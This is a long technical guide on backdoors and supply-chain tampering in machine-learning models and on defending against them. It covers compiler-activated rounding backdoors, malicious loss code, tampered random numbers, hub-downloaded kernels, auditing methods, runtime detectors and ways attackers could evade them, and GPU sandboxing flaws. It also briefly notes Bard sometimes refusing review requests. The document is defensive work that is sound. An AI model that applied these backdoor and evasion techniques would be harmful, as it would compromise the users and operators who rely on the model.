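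One partial defence is to run each input twice, the second time with a little random noise added. Noise breaks the exact pattern that triggers the backdoor, so completely different answers suggest that a backdoor is present. This doubles the computation needed to run the model, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise. Clifford and colleagues advise anyone with a safety-critical model to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

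They demonstrated the attack only on TVM. A second version, in which two parallel threads race to write the answer, failed because TVM ran the threads one after the other. Even so, the basic attack undermines checks on a model's graph. For instance, the method Küchler and colleagues used to prove that some models keep users' requests separate assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully.

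### A backdoor that an honest compiler switches on

Chen and colleagues did not tamper with the compiler. They trained models whose backdoors did nothing until an official, unmodified compiler had processed them.

The attack exploits rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of a calculation can affect its last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers routinely reorder calculations. In the paper's example, a small model multiplies its input by 0.1, adds 0.3, subtracts 0.1 and divides by √1. The compiler simplifies this to multiplying by 0.1 and adding 0.2, which is mathematically equivalent but can round differently.

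The differences that compilation introduces in a model's outputs hardly matter in ordinary models. Chen and colleagues ran 100 test images through each of three models before and after compilation. The outputs always differed, by about a millionth or less, but the predicted label never changed.

The attack uses such a difference to change the compiled model's output. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 unless its input exceeds 1.0000004. The attacker designs a trigger for which the original model calculates 1.0000002 and the compiled model 1.0000005, so the neuron activates only in the compiled model. The attacker also trains the later layers to choose a particular label whenever the neuron is active. The attacker has to run the compiler to find the threshold, but most compilers are free to download.

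The main tests covered six image classifiers, three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label no more often than random guessing would, and four backdoor detectors gave the models about the same scores as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced that label for between 96.6 and 100 per cent of images, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 100 per cent. On images without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled versions of each model agreed at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The backdoored models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a user would need a clean model for comparison to notice this.

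An attacker who doesn't know which compiler the victim uses may fail. When Chen and colleagues prepared a model for one compiler and compiled it with another, success varied widely. This dependence on the compiler can also hide the attack. One model gave the attacker's label 99.79 per cent of the time after PyTorch's compiler had compiled it for a GPU, but only at the level of chance in five other settings. Someone who tested the original model on a laptop, or compiled it for the laptop's CPU, would have found nothing. Tests therefore have to use the compiled program that will be deployed, on the same type of hardware.

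Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. In three models, it cut the backdoor's success rate from almost 100 per cent to 24, 18 and 5 per cent, compared with about 10, 10 and 1 per cent for clean models.

### Accidental faults in layer code

Chen and colleagues also looked for unintended compiler effects. They took 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face and adjusted test images until a model's top two labels were almost tied. In 31 models, they found a pattern of pixels that made the compiled version choose a different label at least 80 per cent of the time, even with random values in the rest of the image.

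The paper calls this a significant security risk, but the evidence is weaker than for the deliberate attack. The patterns covered a large part of the image, and the researchers had chosen images that the model already classified with low confidence. An attacker who can edit that much of a picture has easier ways to fool a classifier. The experiment does show that compiling a model with official software can change its decisions, which matters to anyone who approved a model based on tests run before compilation.

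Other accidental faults affect privacy, such as the leaks between users that Küchler and colleagues found in ONNX files. They also cite earlier work on leaks in some mixture-of-experts models, in which each expert selects the tokens it will process from the whole batch. One user's tokens can displace another user's and so affect the other user's answer.

These cases show that an arithmetic fault can go unnoticed in widely used software while the output stays plausible. They don't show that anyone has tampered with a kernel, and they are a poor guide to how long deliberate tampering would go unnoticed. An accidental fault usually affects some ordinary inputs, so users may eventually complain about odd answers, but a backdoor with a rare trigger gives them nothing to complain about. Because a faulty kernel and a sabotaged one can look the same from outside, an operator who finds wrong results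 should save a copy of the compiled files before replacing them.

### Training code that plants a backdoor

A training program repeatedly measures how wrong a model's answers are and adjusts the model's weights to reduce this measure, called the loss. With one common formula, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and one that gives it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. Someone who controls the code that computes the loss can therefore decide what the model learns.

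In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the code that calculates the loss. The altered code calculated the normal loss for a batch of training examples, then calculated a second loss on copies of the examples with a trigger added and the label changed. It returned a combination of the two. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never has access to the training data or the finished model. The attacker therefore can't decide in advance how much importance to give each loss, so the code did this during training by comparing the directions in which the two losses would push the model's weights.

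The table gives the results of five experiments. Each pair of figures compares a normally trained model with a backdoored one.

| Normal task | Trigger | Accuracy on normal task | Success on attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% and 65.3% | 0% and 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% and 68.9% | 0% and 99% |
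| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | 69.1% and 68.7% | 0% and 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% and 86.9% | 4% and 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% and 91.3% | 53% and 98% |

The object classifiers labelled any image containing the trigger as "hen". The face counter is more worrying, because the trigger switched it to a different task, recognising four particular people. Its success rate at this task was a modest 62 per cent, but the model was designed to count faces. In the film experiment, the backdoored model rated 98 per cent of reviews that mentioned Ed Wood as positive, compared with 53 per cent for the normal model, so the backdoor accounts for 45 points. An attacker wouldn't have to edit any reviews to trigger this backdoor, since reviewers already mention him.

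The attack made training slower and used more memory, though altering only one batch in ten reduced this overhead considerably. A developer would notice the slowdown only if they knew how long the same training run normally took on the same hardware.

Automated tests offered little protection at the time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular PyTorch projects, including Transformers, and found that their tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Testing the value could also miss the attack. When a model was trained from scratch, the malicious code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2. An untrained model that guesses among 1,000 labels has a loss of about 6.9, so a quick test on a new model would have produced normal results.

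This attack directly affects only people who train or fine-tune a model, but its results can spread much further than those of a bad kernel because the backdoor ends up in the weights. It then works even on computers with a clean framework, and the developer may sign and publish the model without knowing about the backdoor. The malicious code is ordinary Python, which a careful reviewer can read. The attacker may already be on the team. Gao and colleagues cite ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging an AI project.

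### Tampering with random numbers

Training programs use random numbers for tasks such as shuffling the data. Clifford and colleagues' comparison includes an earlier attack that planted backdoors just by changing the order of the training examples. It worked 45 per cent of the time on average (range 16 to 91 per cent) and barely affected normal accuracy. Every example in such an attack can be genuine and correctly labelled, so inspecting the dataset would find nothing wrong.

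Some safety guarantees also depend on random numbers. Gao and colleagues list random-number generators among the parts of a machine-learning system that attackers can compromise, and cite 2024 work by Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson on randomised smoothing. This technique adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs a classifier on each and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a formula gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the result.

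A common version of the formula multiplies the spread of the noise by a number that depends on the vote. Suppose the program is set to use noise with a spread of 0.5, and about 97.7 per cent of the copies receive the same label. The number for that vote is 2, so the program guarantees that no change to the input smaller than 0.5 × 2 = 1 will alter the answer. If a tampered generator actually produced noise with a spread of 0.25, the correct distance would be only 0.5, and the guarantee would be false even though the classifier and the formula were working properly. Measuring the noise would expose tampering this crude, but few people would think to do so.

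### Ready-built kernels from a hub

Most users have always run kernels that somebody else compiled, because PyTorch's wheels contain them. The `kernels` package also lets Transformers download a faster version of an operation from a Hugging Face repository while the model is loading, so a kernel can arrive after PyTorch is installed and come from a different publisher. Downloading a ready-built kernel is convenient because building one can be slow and needs the right compiler for the GPU.

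The project's lock file does not cover a kernel that arrives this way, because it records only packages from an index. The kernel also has its own repository, so pinning the model to a commit does not pin the kernel. A user can read the Python files in that repository, but the compiled part presents the same difficulty as the infected BERT program.

Hugging Face's main protection is the trust flag, which Transformers now requires for kernels from outside `kernels-community`. The flag does not check what a kernel calculates, and users of official kernels rely on the security of Hugging Face's accounts and build process. A user who sets the flag to run a model's own Python files also gives up this protection against outside kernels in the same call.

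Users who don't need the extra speed can leave the `kernels` package out. They can also ask Transformers for the plain version of attention in the model's own Python file:

```py
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "HuggingFaceTB/SmolLM2-135M",
    attn_implementation="eager",
)
```

The multiplication by 0.125 is then a readable line of Python, although PyTorch still uses compiled kernels to multiply the matrices. The loss of speed may not matter for a model as small as SmolLM2, but it will on a busy server. There, the operator can instead download an approved kernel once, add its files to the signed manifest and load it from local storage.

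## Auditing and testing model code

A reviewer has to find out what a kernel or modelling file computes before approving it. Comparing the file with a version that other people already use takes a few minutes. Reading the differences or inspecting the model's graph takes longer. Running the model beside a reference and monitoring it in use take the most effort, and both run the untrusted code, so they need an isolated machine.

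### Comparing the file with a known version

Many custom modelling files began as copies of a file in Transformers. The `transformers_version` entry in `config.json` usually records which release saved the model, so that release is a good starting point. The user can unpack its wheel without installing it, as in the timm example, and compare the two files in Bash:

```sh
plain() { python -c 'import ast, sys
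print(ast.unparse(ast.parse(open(sys.argv[1]).read())))' "$1"; }

diff -u <(plain reference.py) <(plain candidate.py)
```

Python's `ast` module reads source code without running it. Here it writes out both files in the same layout without comments, which removes most harmless differences. Using `diff` with spaces ignored would be risky because it could hide changes in indentation, which determines which lines belong to an `if` or a loop in Python.

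A backdoor may be only a few lines long. In the files that Briglia and colleagues prepared for a test of human reviewers, the altered code made up 1 to 1.5 per cent of each file, which would be 15 to 23 lines in a file of 1,500.

Model code can differ from a reference even when nobody has tampered with it. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 on PyTorch's hub doesn't quite match the original paper, and that a popular community version differs from both. If the comparison prints hundreds of lines, the user has probably picked the wrong reference, and comparing against a few neighbouring releases may produce a much shorter list.

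A new architecture has no trusted version. The user can compare its code with that of the most similar existing architecture, or with an earlier commit that somebody has reviewed, but will still have to read most of the file.

### How well people spot backdoors

Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners four files to review, a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of Qwen3-VL and BLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ten of the participants were PhD students, one was a master's student and three worked in industry. For the first 15 minutes, they only had to choose which version of each model's code they preferred, and nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten the backdoored BLIP file, for reasons such as coding style and modularity.

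The researchers then warned them that the files might contain a backdoor, described how a backdoor behaves, and gave them another five minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

These conditions were easier than a real audit in one way, because the participants were given the right files and didn't have to search a whole repository. But 20 minutes is very little time for four files, and the clean files were unlabelled, so the participants had no version that they knew to be clean. With so few participants, the result is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about a third.

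In the earlier study by Langford and colleagues, 11 people from one university computer science department, five of them undergraduates, had two minutes to review each file and knew that a backdoor might be present. They found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored files (37 per cent), although the paper's text gives the number as 10. They also suspected something in 10 of 25 reviews of clean files. Childress and colleagues describe the 37 per cent as a share of professional reviewers, but it is a share of file reviews, and nearly all the reviewers were students.

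The average depends heavily on which backdoors the reviewers saw. They found the one in EfficientNetV2 four times out of five and the one in GoogLeNet one time out of eight. Counted the same way, the newer study's result is 1 of 28, but it used different files and backdoors, so the drop doesn't show that reviewers have become worse.

The students most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights from a Dropbox address, followed by code that rescales images using fixed numbers. Both were harmless, though an attacker could misuse either. People with a background in ordinary software tend to look for downloads and odd constants, so they may miss a backdoor made of arithmetic, which resembles the rest of the file.

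One of the backdoors relied on lookalike letters. In some lines the variable `x` was really a Cyrillic or Coptic character, so code that seemed to update one variable updated another. The editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, yet only one of six reviews identified the backdoor. A search finds such letters immediately:

```sh
LC_ALL=C grep -n '[^[:print:][:space:]]' candidate.py
```

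Matches in comments are usually authors' names or foreign words. A match in a variable name is a good reason to stop.

AI reviewers might do better than human ones, but the evidence comes from two systems that are now obsolete. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored files to GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. Bard identified many of the backdoors, but it also often flagged harmless code and sometimes refused to answer. GPT-3.5 found none, so the paper's claim that language models outperform humans depends on Bard alone.

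Someone who wants to use a current model as a reviewer can first test it by adding a published backdoor to a clean file and submitting both versions several times. If the model gives as many warnings about the clean file as about the backdoored one, its warnings are of little use.

### Reading the lines that differ

A backdoor's detector and its effect both leave traces in the code. The table lists signs from published attacks, with common innocent explanations.

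| What to look for | Its use in a backdoor | An innocent use |
|---|---|---|
| A late layer that receives token numbers (`input_ids`) | Comparing each token with the trigger | Working out which positions are padding |
| A stored constant (`register_buffer`) | Holding the trigger's number or a steering vector | Holding a table of word positions |
| Several operations in a row with no learned weights | Building logic gates | Activation functions such as Mish |
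| A change to one fixed output, such as `x[:, 3] += ...` | Making a chosen class win | Blocking a token the model must not produce |
| Copying between places in a batch | Sending one user's answer to another | Reordering candidate sentences during generation |

Constants need particular care because the Python file may not show their values. In the sample code that Briglia and colleagues published, the trigger's number and the steering vector both start as zeros. The loader replaces them with the real values when it copies the weights, so a reviewer who reads only the Python file sees a layer that adds zero.

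It helps to check how the program gets each constant. Anyone can recalculate SmolLM2's position table from `rope_theta` and the width of its attention heads. But a steering vector can't be calculated from any setting, so the program has to load it from a file. If the vector has its own entry in the weights file, an auditor can find it by comparing the tensor names in the safetensors header with those of the original model, without loading either model.

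Langford and colleagues suggest a way to reduce how much code a reviewer has to read. If the attacker doesn't know the model's weights, the attacker's detector has to read data that the attacker can still interpret, such as the raw input, the final scores or the output of a frozen layer. The reviewer can trace the variables that hold this data and skip code that never uses them.

This works well for a model that will be trained from scratch, but not for one that comes with its weights. Küchler and colleagues found the constant for their cache detector, 27.06, by running the trigger phrase through Gemma once. The detector never reads the prompt directly, so a reviewer who followed only the raw input could miss it.

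### Inspecting the graph

A graph can reveal a connection that is hard to see in code spread over several functions and files. Bober-Irizar and colleagues identified a link between the input and the output as one of the main principles for building architectural backdoors. In an ordinary image classifier, the picture enters at the first layer, and each later layer receives the results of earlier ones. A second path from the picture to a late layer needs an explanation, especially if it bypasses every learned layer. Many good models have skip connections, which carry data past a block of layers, but these normally carry the results of a learned layer rather than the raw input.

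The other thing to look for is a constant that training didn't produce, particularly one that the graph compares with data from the input.

Looking at the picture alone won't be enough for a large model. Gemma-2B's graph has more than 4,000 operations, and two of the attacks by Küchler and colleagues together added 19. If the user has a trusted graph from the same exporter with the same settings, a count by type narrows the search:

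```py
from collections import Counter
import onnx

def operations(path):
    graph = onnx.load(path, load_external_data=False).graph
    return Counter(node.op_type for node in graph.node)

print(operations("candidate.onnx") - operations("reference.onnx"))
```

The count for their backdoor would include comparisons such as `GreaterOrEqual` and the copying operation `ScatterND`. It leaves out operations inside the branches of an `If`, so the user should open any `If` in a viewer.

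Langford and colleagues warn that torchviz, a tool for drawing PyTorch models, shows only the parts with learned parameters and so leaves out most architectural backdoors. They also found that part of the clean graph of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, looks very much like a backdoor.

According to Childress and colleagues, comparing graphs often fails if the attacker has spread the logic over many layers. This is a serious problem for someone looking for a suspicious structure. An exact comparison with a trusted graph would still list every added operation, wherever it was, but the developer must have kept the original graph. A compiler may also have rearranged the graph so much that its operations can no longer be matched to those in the original.

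Users should inspect the version that they will run. Many exporters create a graph by running the Python model on an example and recording the operations. The recording leaves out any `if` branch that only the trigger activates, so the exported graph lacks a backdoor that is still in the Python model. Later steps can also change the graph, so Langford and colleagues recommend checking it after all compiler optimisations. This check would still miss backdoors that are activated by rounding in a compiler that hasn't been tampered with, because they are in the weights and add no path to the graph.

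### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether one user's request can influence another's answer when a server processes both in the same batch. The check runs on the model's ONNX graph before deployment and doesn't require knowing a backdoor's trigger.

The program numbers each user in the batch, then follows every value through the graph and records the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it. Suppose the patient is user 1 and the attacker is user 2.

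| Value | Lowest | Highest | Who can influence it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A model weight | +∞ | −∞ | Nobody |
| A number from the patient's prompt | 1 | 1 | The patient |
| That number multiplied by a weight | 1 | 1 | The patient |
| The attacker's answer in a model with the Get backdoor | 1 | 2 | Both |

When an operation combines two values, the program keeps the smaller of their lowest numbers and the larger of their highest. Because of the infinities, a weight never changes these numbers. If a value's lowest and highest numbers differ, at least two users have influenced it, and no later operation can make the numbers equal again. The program therefore doesn't have to store a full list of users for each of the millions of values in a model.

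Each type of operation has its own rule for handling labels. Adding two tables combines their labels position by position, reshaping a table moves the labels with the data, and matrix multiplication gives each result the combined labels of all the numbers that contribute to it. Each user's final answer should have only that user's label.

The Get backdoor fails this check even while it is dormant, because its copying operation can select either the attacker's scores or the patient's, and the labels cover both possibilities. A pass therefore applies to every prompt of the size checked, including prompts with triggers that nobody has thought of. Ordinary testing can't guarantee this. The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, on a server with 32 virtual processors.

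The proof assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully and that the server returns each answer to the right person. The program doesn't check for leaks through timing. Because a backdoor might activate only at a certain input size, the operator has to check every size the server will use.

The program also can't handle every model. In the researchers' survey of 1,680 ONNX files, 1,050 neither passed nor failed. The check requires a fixed size for every table in the model, a specified dimension that separates the users, and a rule for each operation. An engineer deploying one model will know its settings and may be able to run the check on a model that the bulk survey couldn't handle.

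Passing this test shows only that the model keeps users' data separate. Briglia and colleagues built a steering backdoor that changes the answer to the request containing the trigger but moves no data between users, so a model with that backdoor could pass.

### Testing against a reference

In differential testing, the user runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If both implementations use identical weights, the comparison can reveal a faulty conversion, a changed constant or a kernel that calculates attention incorrectly.

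The two implementations should run in separate processes, since a custom class can replace the library's own class in memory. The following code assumes that `model` is SmolLM2 in 32-bit precision. The user runs it once for each version and changes the output file's name:

```py
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

torch.manual_seed(0)
tokens = torch.randint(0, 49152, (4, 64))
with torch.no_grad():
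    scores = model.eval()(tokens).logits
save_file({"scores": scores.contiguous()}, "candidate.safetensors")
```

A third process loads both files and finds the largest difference. Comparing the scores is better than comparing the generated text, because the most likely word often stays the same even when the scores change. If the scores differ, comparing the outputs layer by layer shows where the difference begins.

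If the candidate is an edited copy of the reference and both run on the same machine with the same version of PyTorch, the scores will often match exactly, so a tolerance of zero is a reasonable start. Implementations that add numbers in a different order need some tolerance for rounding.

A good way to choose that allowance is to measure how much the trusted version's outputs vary when it runs with different batch sizes, on a CPU and a GPU, and with plain and fast attention. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.00002, a limit of 0.0001 leaves a comfortable margin, and a difference of 0.01 needs investigating.

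Large scores usually have larger rounding errors, so PyTorch's comparison function, `torch.allclose`, combines a fixed allowance with a proportional one:

|a − b| ≤ fixed + proportional × |b|

If the permitted difference is 0.00001 plus 0.0001 times the score, a score of 20 may differ by up to 0.00201, but a score of 0 by only 0.00001.

Small changes to a model's calculations are much harder to detect in low-precision number formats. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has between two and three. Near 0.73, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart. The altered attention kernel described earlier gave the first token a share of 0.723 instead of 0.731. These values are only two steps apart in bfloat16, so ordinary rounding errors accumulated over thirty layers could hide the change.

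Repeating the test in 32-bit precision greatly reduces rounding errors but not the error caused by a wrong multiplier. However, the 32-bit test may use a different kernel and never run the altered one, so the user also needs a test in the format that the server will use. For attention, they can run the kernel on a few small matrices and compare its results with a 64-bit calculation.

### Why random tests miss triggers

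A dormant backdoor, such as the language-model gate in the earlier example, can pass all these tests with a difference of exactly zero. The chance that a random test includes the trigger falls quickly as the trigger gets longer.

The table assumes a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a trigger that works anywhere in the text. The last column is the time needed to try every combination at 100,000 tokens a second.

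| Trigger | Combinations | Expected appearances in a million random positions | Time to try them all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One token | 150,000 | About 7 | 1.5 seconds |
| Two tokens in a row | 22.5 billion | About 0.00004 | 2.6 days |
| Three tokens in a row | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1,070 years |

Testing every token in the vocabulary takes so little compute that there is no reason to rely on random sampling. A test that samples a million random positions would still miss a particular token about one time in 800.

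Some triggers work only at one position in the prompt. The phrase `@@get`, for example, has to come at the start, so a million random tokens split into prompts of 1,000 tokens give only 1,000 chances to trigger it. Tests should also include realistic text, because it contains common words and phrases that random tokens rarely form.

Childress and colleagues review more targeted ways to search for triggers. Fuzzing makes many changes to an input and watches for sudden jumps in the model's answers, but it takes too much computation to be practical if the trigger has several parts. Trigger inversion, which the tool Neural Cleanse uses, looks for the smallest change that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. It has worked on simple image triggers.

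Trigger inversion works through small improvements, so it needs a signal that shows when a guess is closer to the trigger. The token gate provides almost no such signal, because it barely responds even to the token next to the trigger.

Another tool, DeBackdoor, searches through families of likely triggers, such as shapes, patches and blended patterns. The survey reports that it achieves near-perfect detection with clean examples equal to less than 1 per cent of the training data. The search works only if the trigger belongs to one of those families, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

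Formal verification can prove that no input within a small distance of a given example activates a backdoor. For a photograph, this might cover every version in which no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. A sticker next to a number plate is a much larger change, so the proof wouldn't apply to it. Verifying large models also takes a great deal of computation.

Langford and colleagues tried to stop the trigger from working without having to find it. They placed small trainable layers before and after the model, so that the backdoored code received a slightly distorted input. This disrupted the backdoors in their paper while largely preserving accuracy. However, the user has to train the added layers, and the method doesn't carry over easily to a backdoor whose trigger detector reads integer token IDs.

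### Watching internal states in use

If nobody finds the trigger before deployment, a defender may still detect the backdoor when someone uses it. Briglia and colleagues built a detector that tracks how a model's hidden state changes from one layer to the next.

The detector uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hidden states from neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions. In the earlier example, a steering vector changed the hidden state from (0.4, −1.2, 0.7) to (2.4, −1.2, −0.3). The similarity between those two is 0.56, which could stand out if clean requests normally gave values close to 1.

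The detector calculates 12 similarities per request for BLIP and 108 for Qwen3-VL, three for each of 36 steps between layers. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns what these numbers look like for clean requests and flags unusual combinations. The operator doesn't need a clean copy of the model, because a dormant backdoor leaves the hidden states unchanged.

On BLIP, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered requests, or 92.4 per cent, and wrongly flagged 9.93 per cent of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered requests and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of clean ones. The clean requests for Qwen3-VL did not contain its trigger word, "image", so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would flag that word in a model that hasn't been tampered with.

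A false-alarm rate of 2.6 per cent means about 2,600 false alarms in 100,000 clean requests. If another ten requests contained the trigger and the detector caught them all, only one alarm in 261 would be real, and an operator who blocked every flagged request would mostly turn away honest users. The rate is uncertain because it comes from 13 false alarms in 500 requests. The true rate could plausibly be between 1.5 and 4.4 per cent, which would mean 1,500 to 4,400 false alarms. BLIP's rate would produce about 9,930.

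Briglia and colleagues made the alarms more useful by adding a step that identifies which word contributed most to an alarm. With Qwen3-VL, this step picked the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing that word cleared the alarm in 491. With BLIP, it picked the right word in 1,410 of 1,500 cases, and removing or correcting the word cleared 1,318 alarms.

An operator could therefore group the alarms by word. If one word appeared far more often than the rest, they could put it in several prompts and run them through both the suspect model and a reference model. A large difference between the two models that appeared only with that word would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the alarms alone.

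An attacker who knows about the detector could probably avoid it. The researchers acknowledge that the attacker could spread the steering over several layers or design it to keep neighbouring layers similar, and they did not test the detector against either method. If ten layers in the three-number example each added a tenth of the vector, the total shift would be the same, but no similarity between neighbouring layers would fall below 0.98, ignoring the layers' own changes.

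This detector cannot find backdoors that leave the hidden states normal. For example, the Get attack copies the scores after the last layer, and an attacker can also force a classifier's answer by editing its final scores. Finding these backdoors still requires checking the code or the graph.

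## Isolating model code and responding to a bad release

Some harmful code will pass every check, so an unfamiliar model should first run in an environment with no access to passwords and no way to send data out.

### A first run with nothing to steal

The malware in the Trivy scanner looked for the kinds of data to keep away from such code. On build servers that companies ran themselves, it searched more than 50 places for SSH keys, cloud and database passwords, VPN settings, cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). A work laptop holds many of these, but a container, an isolated environment with its own files, holds only those that somebody puts there.

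The user can download the model on a connected machine, because downloading files doesn't run them:

```sh
hf download sgugger/custom-resnet50d \
  --revision ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292 \
  --local-dir classifier
```

The user then loads the model offline. In this example, `model-test` is a container image the user has built from approved packages. It includes a script, `check.py`, that loads the model and prints its answers.

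```sh
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges --user nobody \
  --env HF_HOME=/tmp/hf --env HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
  --volume "$PWD/classifier:/model:ro" \
  model-test python /app/check.py
```

The first line cuts off the network, including the DNS lookups through which `torchtriton` sent out stolen files, and makes the container's files read-only. The second removes administrative powers. Transformers copies custom model code to disk before importing it, so `/tmp` stays writable, but its contents disappear when the container stops.

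A server that answers requests can't be offline, but it can accept connections only from one internal gateway and start none itself. The gateway can hold any passwords for storage or databases. A cloud server also needs a rule blocking the metadata service that many clouds run at 169.254.169.254, because that service can give credentials to any program on the machine that requests them. The Trivy malware tried that address, and Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends blocking it for untrusted workloads.

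Conversion should run in its own container, separate from serving, because the converter may have to run the publisher's Python. That code can also change the weights during conversion. If the conversion only renames or repacks the weights, the user can compare the old and new files with a short script that never imports the publisher's code. The user should then copy only the converted file to the serving machine.

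### Isolation with a GPU

An ordinary container shares the host's operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape the container. Using a GPU adds more shared software. Containers usually access the GPU through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs on the host with full administrative rights.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in that toolkit with a severity of 9.0. Whenever a container started, a setup program on the host read environment variables from the container's image. A malicious image could use one of these variables to make the setup program load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the whole machine. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw. Red Hot Cyber lists two earlier flaws, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359, that could also lead to full control of the host.

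INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), published on 1 July, describes another flaw, a time-of-check to time-of-use error that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no workaround.

Exploiting the 2025 flaw required a malicious container image, because the variables came from the image and not from the model's files. Users who loaded a stranger's model into their own image would not have been exposed. Running a stranger's ready-made image is therefore riskier than running a stranger's model, although the toolkit should be up to date in either case. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which has its own operating system.

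gVisor is a sandbox that puts an extra layer between a container and the host. It handles most requests to the operating system itself, so the program seldom reaches the real one. This works less well for a GPU. As gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, the sandbox forwards a fixed list of GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host and blocks the rest. If the driver mishandles a request on the list, an attacker inside the sandbox can exploit the error. gVisor also supports only certain driver versions, so a user may have to update gVisor before installing a driver's security fix.

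| Method | What separates the model code from the host | Can it use a GPU? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Rules in an operating system that both share | Yes | A flaw in the shared system or the toolkit can expose the host |
| gVisor | A layer that handles most system requests | Yes, with certain NVIDIA models and drivers | Little protection against driver flaws |
| MicroVM on Google's Kubernetes service | A small virtual machine with its own operating system | No | Takes one to two seconds to start, compared with under 0.2 for gVisor |
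| Virtual machine with its own GPU | A full virtual machine | Yes | Ties up a whole GPU |
| Separate computer | Separate hardware | Yes | Cost, and any network connection to other machines |

The microVM's lack of GPU support is a limit of Google's service, not of virtual machines in general. Google also warns against letting sandboxed programs take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other.

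Adding a GPU to a sandbox doesn't have to loosen its other restrictions. NVIDIA says that in its own sandbox, the network and file rules stay the same when a user adds a GPU.

Loading a model for the first time rarely requires a GPU. A small model such as SmolLM2 runs on a CPU, so the user can test it in a virtual machine that doesn't use NVIDIA's driver. A later GPU test is necessary because an altered GPU kernel or a compiler-activated backdoor may do nothing on a CPU. A virtual machine with its own GPU is the best place for that test, and gVisor is a reasonable substitute on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

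### What a sandbox lets through

A sandbox doesn't change what a model computes. A moderation filter with a backdoor can approve a banned picture even in the strictest sandbox, and the picture will then appear on the website. If a coding assistant writes an unsafe line of code, that line leaves the sandbox when a programmer copies it. The operator can't block the model's output, because that output is the reason for running the model.

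A model's outputs can also carry stolen data, such as the weights that Gao and colleagues hid in generated images or the answers that the Get attack passed to another user.

A test run that shows nothing harmful is weak evidence that code is safe. On developers' machines, the Trivy malware installed a small program that waited five minutes before first contacting its controller. On 20 March the controller replied only with a link to a music video, but by 22 March it was serving working malware. Someone who watched the program for an hour on 20 March would have seen an odd connection but no attack.

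### Checking the code on a remote server

A company that sends its data to someone else's server can't hash the files there, but hardware attestation gives it a signed report of what the server loaded. The company can check this report before sending any data. The server runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's owner can't read it.

Tinfoil, a company that runs open models this way, describes the steps in *Backend infrastructure*. The processor hashes the firmware, which runs first, and then the core of the operating system. A start-up program checks a configuration file against a hash that the processor has already measured. The weights load too late for the processor to measure them, so the system compares them with a hash in that configuration file. It also checks that each GPU is in confidential mode, and the server doesn't start if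 any GPU fails this check.

Many systems combine these measurements in a register, a small store that a program can add to but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value followed by the next component's hash)

Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. The processor signs the report with a key that depends on a secret in the chip, so ordinary software can't forge the report.

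The report is useful only if someone compares it with the right values. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements, depending on the processor.

| Service | Who compares the measurements | Where the expected values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere on AMD processors | A program on the customer's own machine, with NVIDIA's service for the GPU | Signed policy files in a public repository |
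| Cohere on Intel processors | Intel's attestation service, whose signed result the customer's program checks | A policy registered with Intel and published in the same repository |
| Tinfoil | The customer's software checks a router, and the router checks the model's server | A signed build record in a public log |

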